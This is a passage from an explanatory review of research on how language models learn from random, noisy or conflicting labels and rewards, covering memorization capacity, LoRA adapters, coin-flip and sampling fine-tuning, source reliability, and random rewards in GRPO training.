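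The rule and the corrupted labels were easier to separate in an earlier experiment with a different activation function and loss. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) found in *To grok or not to grok* that neurons with regular wave patterns carried the rule, while less regular neurons stored the corrupted labels. Removing the less regular neurons lowered accuracy on the corrupted examples, but accuracy on new examples stayed high.

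Weight decay could also erase these memories during training. With 35% of the labels corrupted, a network with enough weight decay ended near 65% accuracy on its training labels and 100% on new sums. It gave the true answer even on examples it had seen only with a false one. Doshi and colleagues observed that such networks first learned both the rule and the false labels, then lost the false labels while still training on them.

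### Measuring storage in bits

The amount that a model stores is easiest to measure with random data, because no rule can help to predict it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, count memorized information as

memorized bits = log₂(1/Q) − log₂(1/p).

Q is the probability of the data under the process that generated it, and p is the probability that the trained model gives it. For a fair coin-flip label, Q is 0.5. A model that gives the stored label a probability of 0.99 has memorized 0.986 bits, and a model that gives it 0.5 has memorized none. If the labels are split 70/30, a model that has learned only those frequencies has also memorized zero bits, because Q already includes them.

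Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models from scratch on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a set of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and a full sequence carried 704. As the dataset grew, the amount of information each model stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not go toward storage.

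At 3.6 bits per parameter, the addition model in *Reason to Rote* could hold about 11 million bits. An answer between 2,000 and 9,999 contains at most 13 bits, so all 40,000 training answers would take up about 520,000 bits, or 5% of that capacity. The model could have memorized the whole training set without learning to add, but it learned addition first. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text started to generalize once the data exceeded their capacity, possibly because they then had to share information between examples. The addition result shows that a model can also learn a rule when its training data is far below its capacity.

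In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on modular division to test how capacity affects learning. Some models had more than enough capacity to store the training answers but still learned the rule without memorizing them first. Larger models memorized the answers first and learned the rule later, a delay known as grokking. According to Song and Ye, this happened because larger models did both faster, but memorization sped up more than learning the rule did.

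They also measured how long the models took to fit random labels. If f is the share of a model's capacity that the labels take up, the time was roughly

12.1 × e^(11.1 f) epochs.

This formula gives 15 epochs when the labels fill 2% of the capacity, 37 epochs at 10% and about 3,100 at 50%. A nearly full model can appear unable to memorize labels that it would learn with more training. The formula used a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, far below the figure of Morris and colleagues. Strong weight decay and dropout probably contributed to the gap, so neither number is a fixed property of transformers.

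### How much an adapter can hold

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the capacity of low-rank adapters with the same kind of random sequences. The table gives the results, in bits per trainable parameter, for a frozen model with 2.2 million parameters. Feed-forward layers, unlike attention layers, process each token separately.

| What trains | Trainable parameters | After 16,000 steps | After 256,000 steps |
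|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| Rank 16, all layers | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Rank 5, feed-forward layers | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Rank 3, all layers | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| Rank 8, attention layers | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| Rank 1, all layers | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

An adapter stored somewhat less per parameter than the whole model. An adapter on the feed-forward layers stored about 50% more than one of similar size on the attention layers. The amount stored was still growing slowly after 256,000 steps, so these figures are lower bounds.

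Pretraining did not increase how much random data an adapter could store. An adapter on a frozen model with random weights stored 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model could not give any token a high probability. After Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that scaled all the logits, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than the same adapter stored on a pretrained model.

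On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rank-1 adapter with 550,000 parameters stored 98% of the information in 800 random sequences and 54% of the information in 3,200. With 6,400 sequences, it stored nothing by this measure, but it still improved the model's predictions of random sequences in general. Before training, a random sequence took an average of 1,068 bits to encode because the model's predictions were suited to ordinary text. After training, random sequences outside the training set took about 840 bits.

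The 2,048 tokens were equally common, and a model that had learned only to give them equal probability would need 704 bits to encode a sequence. The adapter had moved about 60% of the way to this uniform output prior without storing any one sequence. But the measure counts a sequence as stored only when its code falls below 704 bits, so the adapter might have held partial information about some of the sequences.

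### Room for 10,000 coin flips

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 yes/no questions and chooses each label by a fair coin flip. The labels contain 10,000 bits. Tan and colleagues calculate that a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of such a model has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold 80 million bits, 8,000 times what the labels require. Even the smallest adapter in the table stored about 29,000 bits.

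The rate of 2 bits comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and may differ in larger ones. But 10,000 labels would fill the adapter only if the rate were thousands of times lower.

A very small adapter can lack the capacity to fit a large dataset. Steele trained adapters for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on AG News for 50 epochs. With many wrong labels, adapters of rank 2 and 4 could not fit the whole training set, while those of rank 32 and 64 came close even at 40% label noise.

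A rough calculation is consistent with this result. If Steele used all 120,000 training items, storing the labels at 40% noise would take about 193,000 bits beyond what a model could predict from the topics. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-2 adapter could hold about 74,000 bits, the rank-4 adapter 147,000 and the rank-32 adapter 1.2 million. Slower learning at low ranks could also have contributed, because Steele found that larger adapters began to memorize sooner.

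In most fine-tuning, how often the model sees each label limits what it stores more than its capacity does. Tan and colleagues planted 36 secret eight-digit numbers among ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a rank-4 adapter for three epochs. The adapter's 2.2 million parameters could store millions of bits, and the secrets totaled only about 950. When a secret appeared once in the data, and so three times during training, the adapter stored an average of 4.5 of its 26.4 bits. The average rose to 18.9 bits for secrets that appeared four times in the data and 23.8 for those that appeared 16 times.

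A yes/no label contains far less information than an eight-digit number, so it may need fewer repetitions. But in experiments by Tänzer and colleagues, BERT also memorized hardly any wrong labels in its first few epochs. If a model has not memorized its random labels after three epochs, the most likely remedy is more epochs or a higher learning rate. A larger adapter would help mainly by speeding up memorization.

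## Many answers to the same prompt: coin flips and sampling tasks

When training data pairs the same prompt with different answers, a model has no single label to memorize, and in theory it should learn how often each answer occurs. Experiments with coin flips and random numbers show how closely real language models match this prediction. They also show that a model can reproduce frequencies it describes badly, or fail to sample from a distribution it describes correctly.

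### Coins with a hidden bias

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on flips of four invented coins with names such as KLS and MPQ. In each run, two coins were fair, one favored heads and one favored tails. The bias was 70/30 in half the runs and 80/20 in the other half.

Every training example showed a single flip. A typical prompt was a few lines of Python code that flipped KLS and printed the result, and the label was "H" or "T". Each coin had 15 versions of the code, for a total of 60 distinct prompts, and each prompt appeared 100 times per epoch. For an 80/20 coin, 80 of the 100 copies had one answer and 20 had the other. Training lasted four epochs.

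No single example reveals the bias. Even an ideal observer would need at least 122 independent flips to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% accuracy. After training each model, the researchers asked it whether 100 flips of a coin were more likely to give 70 heads or 80. All the models leaned toward 80, but those trained on 80/20 coins did so more strongly. The strength of this preference let the researchers correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models by the bias in their training data.

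The fine-tuning data contained no questions about probabilities, so the models had learned something about the coins that they could use in a new kind of task. Both models also beat the baseline when betting on a flip or saying which side a coin favored. GPT-4 could tell biased coins from fair ones, but GPT-3.5 could not.

GPT-3.5 essentially failed at these questions when the researchers put up to 200 training examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. They conclude that the fine-tuned models had probably combined the flips during training rather than recalling individual flips when answering.

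### Exaggerated odds

The models got the direction of each bias right but overstated its size. On the training prompts, they gave the more likely side an average probability of about 82% for a 70/30 coin and about 97% for an 80/20 coin. For fair coins, the probabilities stayed near 50%.

This is not what the loss rewards. A model that gives 97% to an answer that is correct 80% of the time has a loss of

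−(0.8 × ln 0.97 + 0.2 × ln 0.03) = 0.726 nats.

Predicting the correct probability would give a loss of 0.500 nats, and predicting equal probabilities would give 0.693. The models therefore had a higher loss on these coins than if they had learned nothing about the bias. Plain cross-entropy training should have pushed them back toward 80%.

Treutlein and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest two possibilities. OpenAI had already trained both models on human preferences, which tends to concentrate probability on a few answers, and this tendency may have persisted. OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, which the researchers used, may also include undisclosed steps. Either could explain why fair coins were unaffected, since a process that exaggerates differences leaves a 50/50 split unchanged.

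The exaggeration also makes the models' descriptions of the coins harder to interpret. A model that reports a bias of 0.97 misstates the bias in its training data but accurately describes its own behavior. The researchers rescored the answers against the learned probabilities instead of the true ones. On the task of writing code that specified the bias, this raised GPT-4's score and lowered GPT-3.5's, so the results do not settle whether the models were describing their training data or their own behavior.

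### Two functions behind one prompt

In the coin experiment, a model could associate what it learned about each coin with the coin's name. A second task, Mixture of Functions, had no such names. For each run, Treutlein and colleagues picked two of five functions: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x/2 rounded down, and the remainder when x is divided by 2. Each of the 6,000 training documents used one of the two functions, chosen at random, and showed three inputs with their outputs. The instructions only asked the model to map an input to an output.

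If the functions were x − 1 and 3x, the correct output for −9 was −10 in about half of the documents and −27 in the other half. The model could not predict which function applied to the first input, so its best option was to give each output a probability of 50%. The first answer usually revealed the function, which made the other two outputs predictable.

GPT-3.5 learned this pattern almost perfectly. It split its probability evenly between the two possible first outputs and used the earlier answers to predict the later ones. This is consistent with the exaggerated coin biases because the split was even.

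The researchers then listed all five functions and asked which ones could have produced the outputs. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the two functions from that run. GPT-3.5 scored low, but above the baseline. It also beat the baseline when asked how many functions there were and what the largest or smallest possible output was. It had therefore learned some facts about the mixture, although no training document mentioned a mixture. However, its descriptions were much less accurate than its outputs.

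### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

The opposite failure is common in models not trained on sampling. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that a coin lands heads with a probability of 0.005 and asked for one flip. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Yet it correctly identified the type of distribution and its parameters in at least 90% of cases for five of six common types.

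The error is in the model's probabilities, so changing how it samples helps little. Raising the sampling temperature flattens the probabilities and lowering it sharpens them, but neither changes their order. Even with the best temperature for each distribution, chosen with knowledge of the right answer, the error fell by only 19%.

Arabi and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. No single coin flip is right or wrong, so they generated 64 answers to each prompt and rewarded each one according to how common it was among the rest:

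reward = 2 × (target probability of the answer − its share of the other answers)

If the target is 30% heads but 60% of the other answers are heads, "heads" earns −0.6 and "tails" earns +0.6. Training therefore makes tails more common until the share of heads approaches 30%. For the coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, the model's probability of heads fell from 0.678 to 0.041, still about eight times the target.

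### Whole distributions or single draws

Ordinary fine-tuning can also teach sampling. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) used low-rank adapters to fine-tune 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt was a request for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters. The 1,988 training prompts covered 24 families of distributions. Another 12 families appeared only in the tests, including the Poisson distribution and a mixture of four bell curves.

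The researchers compared soft and hard labels. The soft labels gave the correct probability of every possible next token:

target for a token = probability of all valid numbers that continue with it / probability of all valid numbers that match the text so far

Suppose the task is to pick a whole number from 1 to 12 with equal probability, and each digit is one token. Four of the twelve numbers start with 1, so the first digit should be 1 with probability 1/3. After that 1, the model should stop or add a 0, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/4.

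Each hard label was a single number drawn from the distribution. Each prompt appeared 16 times per epoch for two epochs, with a new draw every time. For most distributions, 32 draws give only a rough idea of the shape, so a model could do well only by combining what it learned from many prompts.

The table shows the error for five of the models. The error is the average distance between the sampled numbers and where they should have fallen, divided by the width of the range containing the middle 90% of the target distribution.

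| Model | New families: before | Soft | Hard | New parameters: before | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.590 | 0.242 | 0.287 | 0.631 | 0.350 | 0.222 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.332 | 0.154 | 0.163 | 0.232 | 0.175 | 0.089 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.247 | 0.135 | 0.156 | 0.269 | 0.149 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.053 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.104 | 0.120 | 0.265 | 0.083 | 0.057 |

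The two methods reduced the error by a median factor of two to four across all 12 models. The models had become better at turning a description of a distribution into probabilities, even for types of distribution absent from the fine-tuning data, so they had learned more than the answer frequencies of particular prompts.

Training took 1,988 updates with hard labels and 189 with soft labels. The extra updates may have helped most on familiar families. With new parameters for those families, hard labels gave lower error than soft labels for all 12 models, but on new families they did so for only seven. When Baldelli and colleagues gave both methods the same number of updates, the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the proof by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh that sampled hard labels and soft labels have the same average gradient. A model can therefore learn a distribution about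 as well from individual answers as from explicit probabilities, at least when there are many related prompts.

### Random names, fruits and countries

In an earlier study, *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) used mostly uniform target distributions. They asked three chat models for a random number from 1 to 10, and Gemma and Llama 2 each answered 5 more than 60% of the time. After fine-tuning on the uniform distribution, all three models' answers were close to uniform. Llama 2's entropy rose from 1.07 to 2.29 nats, just below the maximum of 2.30 for ten numbers.

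For baby names, the researchers fine-tuned the models on a sample of only 200 names. A model that had learned just this list could produce at most 200 different names, with an entropy of at most 5.30 nats (ln 200). After fine-tuning, Llama 2 produced 490 different names in 1,000 attempts, with an entropy of 5.83 nats, up from 129 names and 3.24 nats. Most of the names that the fine-tuned models produced were not on the list. The researchers stopped training before the loss reached its minimum, which probably increased the variety, since a model that fully minimized the loss would produce only the listed names.

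They then tested whether this variety carries over between tasks. They tuned each model on five of six tasks, which asked for random names, countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations, and tested it on the sixth. Entropy on the omitted task rose substantially for all three models, but for countries and fruits it stayed well below the level the models reached when their training included that task.

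The effect extended to longer texts. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 2 for 1,000 fictional biographies before and after tuning it on all six tasks. The number of people named Evelyn fell from 284 to 11, and the number born in 1985 fell from 764 to 211. But 762 of the 1,000 people were still women, down from 966. The model had learned to vary its answers more without learning the right frequencies for biographies.

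With uniform targets, a model that has learned the distribution looks the same as one that simply gives every valid number about the same probability. Baldelli and colleagues used uneven targets, which can distinguish the two. If their model had only spread its probability evenly, its samples would have fit a bell curve badly.

### Costs and side effects

Training a model to sample can weaken other abilities. Baldelli and colleagues found the clearest loss on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Under strict scoring, the 12 models' average score fell from 49% to 32% with soft labels and to 41% with hard labels. Under more flexible scoring, it fell from 65% to 53% with soft labels and to 55% with hard labels, so some of the loss was in answer format. The researchers suspect that training on bare numbers made the models less likely to write out their reasoning. Average scores on three other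 benchmarks rose slightly.

Arabi and colleagues saw wider damage from cross-entropy training on their much smaller set of 80 distributions. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 10 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 23 points on an instruction-following test. Their reinforcement learning method barely changed either score, though it fit the training distributions less closely. Since the studies used different models and data, the larger loss may not be typical of cross-entropy training.

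Hard-label training can also add variety when the prompt doesn't ask for it. After this training, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B was asked for the best car to buy in 2023, and its suggestions included a "Honda Escape Hybrid Convertible" and a "Chevrolet Ford Explorer", neither of which exists. Its usefulness score on a benchmark of varied replies fell from 3.8 to 2.6, although eight of the 12 models improved on the same benchmark.

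However, after training with either method, at least 10 of the 12 models predicted the next token in ordinary text from seven collections as well as before or better. The models therefore had not become more uncertain about everything, since flattening all their probabilities would have made these predictions worse.

### Learning which source to believe

Sometimes a cue explains why answers conflict. Suppose 70% of the labels for a prompt are "yes", all from one source, and 30% are "no", all from another. A model cannot get its average loss below 0.611 nats without knowing the source, but the loss can fall to zero if the prompt names it. In the Mixture of Functions task, the first answer in each document served as such a cue.

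A cue can also affect how much a model learns from later text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, then fine-tuned the model on definitions that linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, and on separate questions and answers that gave facts about the alias.

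Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, so "xyz" was indeed a queen, while those with the unreliable tag never did. The conflict was between two documents about the same alias, rather than between two labels for one prompt.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on definitions of new aliases, all of them true. A third had the reliable tag, a third the unreliable tag, and a third a tag the model had not seen before. This time the training data included no questions and answers that could show the model whether a definition was right. Even so, the model later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable one. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs with different tags and aliases. The training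 loss was practically the same for definitions with either tag, so the model had learned to predict both kinds equally well but made more use of the ones tagged as reliable.

The effect grew as the tags became more reliable. When the tags were right half the time, the model ignored them and relied on whether a definition agreed with the answers. When the tags were right 95% of the time, they mattered more than agreement, and the model learned false definitions from the usually reliable source better than true ones from the usually unreliable source.

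The model may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable source, rather than to trust the reliable one. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did even better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this result, and it reversed when they combined both stages of training into one.

The mechanism is also uncertain. After the first stage, an update on a definition with the reliable tag was closer in direction to the updates on its questions, so learning the definition would also help with the answers. Linear probes on the model's activations could not predict which tag an alias had come with, at least with the standard word order, so the model probably did not look up the source of a definition when it answered. Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion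 parameters, and it weakened with larger training batches.

### Frequencies and opinions

Suppose a developer trains a model on many answers to the question "Should cities ban cars from their centers?", and 70% of the answers are "yes". If the model then says "yes" 70% of the time, it has matched the proportion in its training data, but this could mean several things.

The model may have learned to randomize on that prompt, as the coin models did, and still argue consistently for one side when someone asks for its reasons. It may have learned that 70% of people in the data support a ban, a statistic it could report without changing its own answer. Or it may have lost its opinion, in which case it would no longer consistently favor either side if the question were reworded or came up as part of a practical decision.

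The sampling experiments mostly concern the first two possibilities. The models had no previously learned answer about an invented coin, and most of the other prompts asked for a random choice, so varied answers were correct.

Predicting survey answers is closer to giving an opinion, but the model is imitating other people. Arabi and colleagues trained models on prompts that stated how people in a country had answered an opinion question and asked for one answer drawn from that distribution, along with a similar task about colored balls. Training removed at least 80% of the error on new prompts of both kinds. When the researchers left out the percentages, so that the model had to infer them from the context, training still removed more than half of the error.

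Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, fine-tuned models on small samples from five large social surveys. The prompts described a respondent's background, and the targets were the shares of similar respondents who had given each answer. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B's answers differed from the full survey's by an average distance of 0.81. Standard fine-tuning reduced this to 0.121, close to the training sample's own distance of 0.135. The model had largely learned the frequencies in its sample, including some of the sampling error.

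Huang and colleagues reduced the distance further, to 0.106, by also training the model on how answers change when one part of a respondent's background changes, such as living in a city instead of the countryside. This combines evidence from many groups, which helps most with groups that have few respondents.

Neither study tested what the models would answer when asked for their own views. The experiment that trained Llama 2 on random answers is more relevant here, because the model already had answers that the training could erase. But most of the questions in that experiment had a correct answer. A similar test for opinions would have to compare the reasons a model gives and its choices in related cases before and after training on conflicting labels.

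## Random rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a reward acts as a label on an answer the model wrote. Training makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. If a coin flip decides every reward, the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Even so, a math model trained on such rewards in 2025 improved its test score by 21.4 percentage points, and researchers still disagree about why.

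### From rewards to advantages

Math problems suit this kind of training because a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one and assign a reward of 1 or 0. A widely used method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

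If four answers get the rewards (1, 0, 1, 0), the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are (1, −1, 1, −1). With rewards of (1, 0, 0, 0), the advantages are about 1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

In its basic form, the update for a group of G answers is

update = (1/G) × Σ advantage × gradient of ln(probability of the answer).

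An answer with an advantage of 1 pushes the model in the same direction as a hard label in ordinary fine-tuning, and one with an advantage of −1 pushes it in the opposite direction. All tokens in an answer share its advantage, so a reward reinforces the answer's method and format as well as its result.

### Why coin flips have no average direction

If fair coin flips decide the rewards, a group of four answers is as likely to receive (1, 0, 1, 0) as (0, 1, 0, 1), which reverses every advantage. Each answer's advantage therefore averages zero. This is true even if most of the answers are correct, because most of the penalized answers are then correct too. A biased coin gives the same result, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero and every answer has the same expected advantage.

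On a yes/no question, coin-flip labels pull the probability of "yes" toward 50%, as in the experiment that trained Llama 2 on random answers. But coin-flip rewards, on average, don't pull that probability in either direction, whatever its current value.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that under random rewards the average gradient is zero but its variance is not. The variance depends on the model and the questions. Each update is therefore a random step, and these steps can add up to a change in the model.

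For example, suppose that a model has two ways of answering and uses one of them 65% of the time. The difference between their logits starts at ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, and is equally likely to go up or down at each step. A probability of 99% corresponds to a difference of 4.60. If the steps are small, the chance that the model reaches 99% before it falls to 1% is

(4.60 + 0.62) / (2 × 4.60) = 57%.

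Random rewards can, by chance, turn a model's moderate habit into a nearly fixed one, but they would train the model out of that habit almost as often. If most runs strengthen the same habit, something besides chance is probably involved.

### The 2025 experiment

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with five kinds of reward. They sampled 16 answers to each question and tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training.

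| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards given with probability 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 all led to similar gains, of about 15 to 20 points, although at 0.001 only 1.6% of groups contained any reward. A probability of zero changed nothing, as expected.

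The effect mostly did not appear in other model families. With random rewards, the Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or not at all, and some got worse. The gains were also smaller on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems are newer than the models' training data. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

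### Clipping and the habit of writing code

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the model from changing too much, it uses clipping, which limits updates based on the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. A positive advantage stops affecting a token once this ratio rises above 1.2, and a negative advantage stops affecting it once the ratio drops below 0.8.

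Within these limits, rewards and penalties still cancel on average. Above the upper limit, only penalties have an effect, which lowers the probability, and below the lower limit, only rewards do, which raises it. A token that starts at 2% has limits of 1.6% and 2.4%. A token that starts at 85% has a lower limit of 68%, but its upper limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore favors tokens that were already likely, even when the rewards are random.

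One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python code while solving a problem, although the model could not run the code. The model wrote code in 65% of its answers before training and in up to 95.6% after training with random rewards. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without code. If these accuracies had stayed the same, the increase in code would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, roughly half of the total gain.

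A test without any training supports the importance of this habit, though strengthening it helps only if it leads to right answers. When the researchers made each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose by 15.0 points, but Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6.

The evidence for clipping as the cause is weaker. Without clipping, random rewards gave no consistent improvement, but some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present clipping bias as the explanation and add that gains from random rewards do not reflect real improvements in capability.

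### Test questions the model had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data had included the MATH-500 benchmark. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly from the incomplete text. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed no problems exactly on the newer LiveMathBench, so general mathematical knowledge probably doesn't explain its MATH-500 completions.

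The researchers then generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in any model's training data. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorized answers. This conclusion is compatible with the clipping explanation, since the tokens of a memorized answer already have high probabilities.

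However, the new test also changed the type of problem. A model's usual ways of solving competition problems may help less with long calculations that have decimal answers. The result therefore shows that random rewards do not improve mathematical ability in general, but it cannot distinguish memorized answers from useful habits.

Part of the original gain may also come from a low starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher before training when Wu and colleagues left out its chat template, the standard text placed around a question. Much of the apparent improvement only brought the model up to the score it already had without the template.

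*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorized answers inside the network. According to Mao and colleagues, it argues that middle layers retrieve an answer and later layers adapt to it. It counts a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterward, but this could also include questions the model had learned to solve.

### Stronger models and changes in entropy

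Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

This comparison of sizes is inconclusive because the unclipped part has no average direction. The sum of random steps grows with the square root of their number, while the sum of steps in a constant direction grows in proportion to their number. A constant push one seventeenth as large would therefore catch up after 17², or 289, updates. In the runs, which are better evidence, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it.

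Chen and colleagues also measured entropy. It fell with clipping, as the model became more confident, and rose without clipping, but accuracy could improve in both cases, so greater confidence alone doesn't explain the gains. On harder training problems, a model can also become more confident in wrong answers.

They instead emphasize how good the model already is. If c of G answers are correct, random rewards cost the correct answers an average of

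c × (G − c) / G

in total advantage, compared with accurate rewards. For a group of 16, this loss is 4 when eight answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. A strong model thus loses less. But the loss equals everything that accurate rewards would have contributed, since coin flips contribute nothing on average. It is also 1.75 when only two answers are correct. The formula helps explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

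Chen and colleagues found that random rewards can also improve models other than Qwen2.5-Math. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on answers from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training, before the training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less, even though it may have been trained on the test questions. However, Chen and colleagues note signs that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 had also been trained on MATH-500, so the Llama result could still reflect memorized answers.

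### The dispute in late 2026

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and consider the question still open, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. They also place random rewards at the end of a scale. If a checker rewards a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, and these errors are random, the useful signal shrinks by a factor of

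1 − a − b.

When 40% of verdicts are wrong in each direction, this factor is 0.2, so the model should still learn, but more slowly. The review covers an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. With 50% flipped, the factor is zero, and the model did not learn. The gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from pure coin flips are therefore an exception to the usual pattern. This matters because 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model.

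Mao and colleagues tested random rewards on versions of OLMo-2 7B saved at many points during its training. The task was to solve newly generated arithmetic word problems. An early version barely improved with either correct or random rewards. For the version saved at the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by only 4.3. Shortly into mid-training, a stage that uses a more selective mix of data, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points.

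That last average comes mainly from four of eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. It was also the best result among 12 versions from mid-training. The worst of the other 11 lost an average of 11.8 points when trained with random rewards, so the gains were unreliable.

To test whether better answers explained the difference, the researchers trained two versions on the same saved answers and random rewards. Each row of the table shows the results of 16 runs, with accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points.

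| Source of the answers | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from either set of answers, so the gains depended on something about the model as well as on the quality of the answers.

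The wording of the prompt mattered too. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. The best run still improved from 20.5% to 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, but no evaluation exceeded 23% when they removed it. The instruction may prompt the model to use methods it already has, which lucky rewards can then strengthen.

These results make it less likely that either memorization or clipping alone explains the improvement. The problems were new, so the model could not have memorized their answers, though its mid-training data included similar problems. Only about 0.24% of training steps had any token outside the clipping range, and some runs with no such steps still improved. However, the loss in the random-reward runs included a small additional term, so the random rewards were not the only influence on the updates.

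Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to test what a model can nearly do. Unlike the labels used to train a linear probe, random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. Picking the best run afterward adds some of this information. A choice among eight runs adds at most three bits, enough to separate a lucky run from a failed one.

### Stronger habits instead of new labels

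Random rewards give a model little to memorize, because each new answer gets a new coin flip. They also do not train it to be indifferent between answers. The result most resembles a new output prior, except that the new frequencies do not come from the labels. Answers with and without code were rewarded at the same rate, yet the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code rose from about two thirds to nearly all. Where the model had memorized test questions, training may have strengthened its recall of answers it had already learned in pretraining.

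Training with random rewards can therefore strengthen what a model already tended to do, and this can look like learning if that tendency is useful. A higher score after training is weak evidence that the rewards were informative. For this reason, Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers also train with random rewards for comparison, use more than one model family, and test on problems written after the model's training data was collected.

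## Flipped and divided preference labels

Developers collect preference labels by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which they prefer. They use these labels for qualities such as helpfulness and politeness, which a program cannot check the way it can check the answer to a math problem. Each label has two possible values, and people can choose the wrong one or disagree.

### From comparisons to a loss

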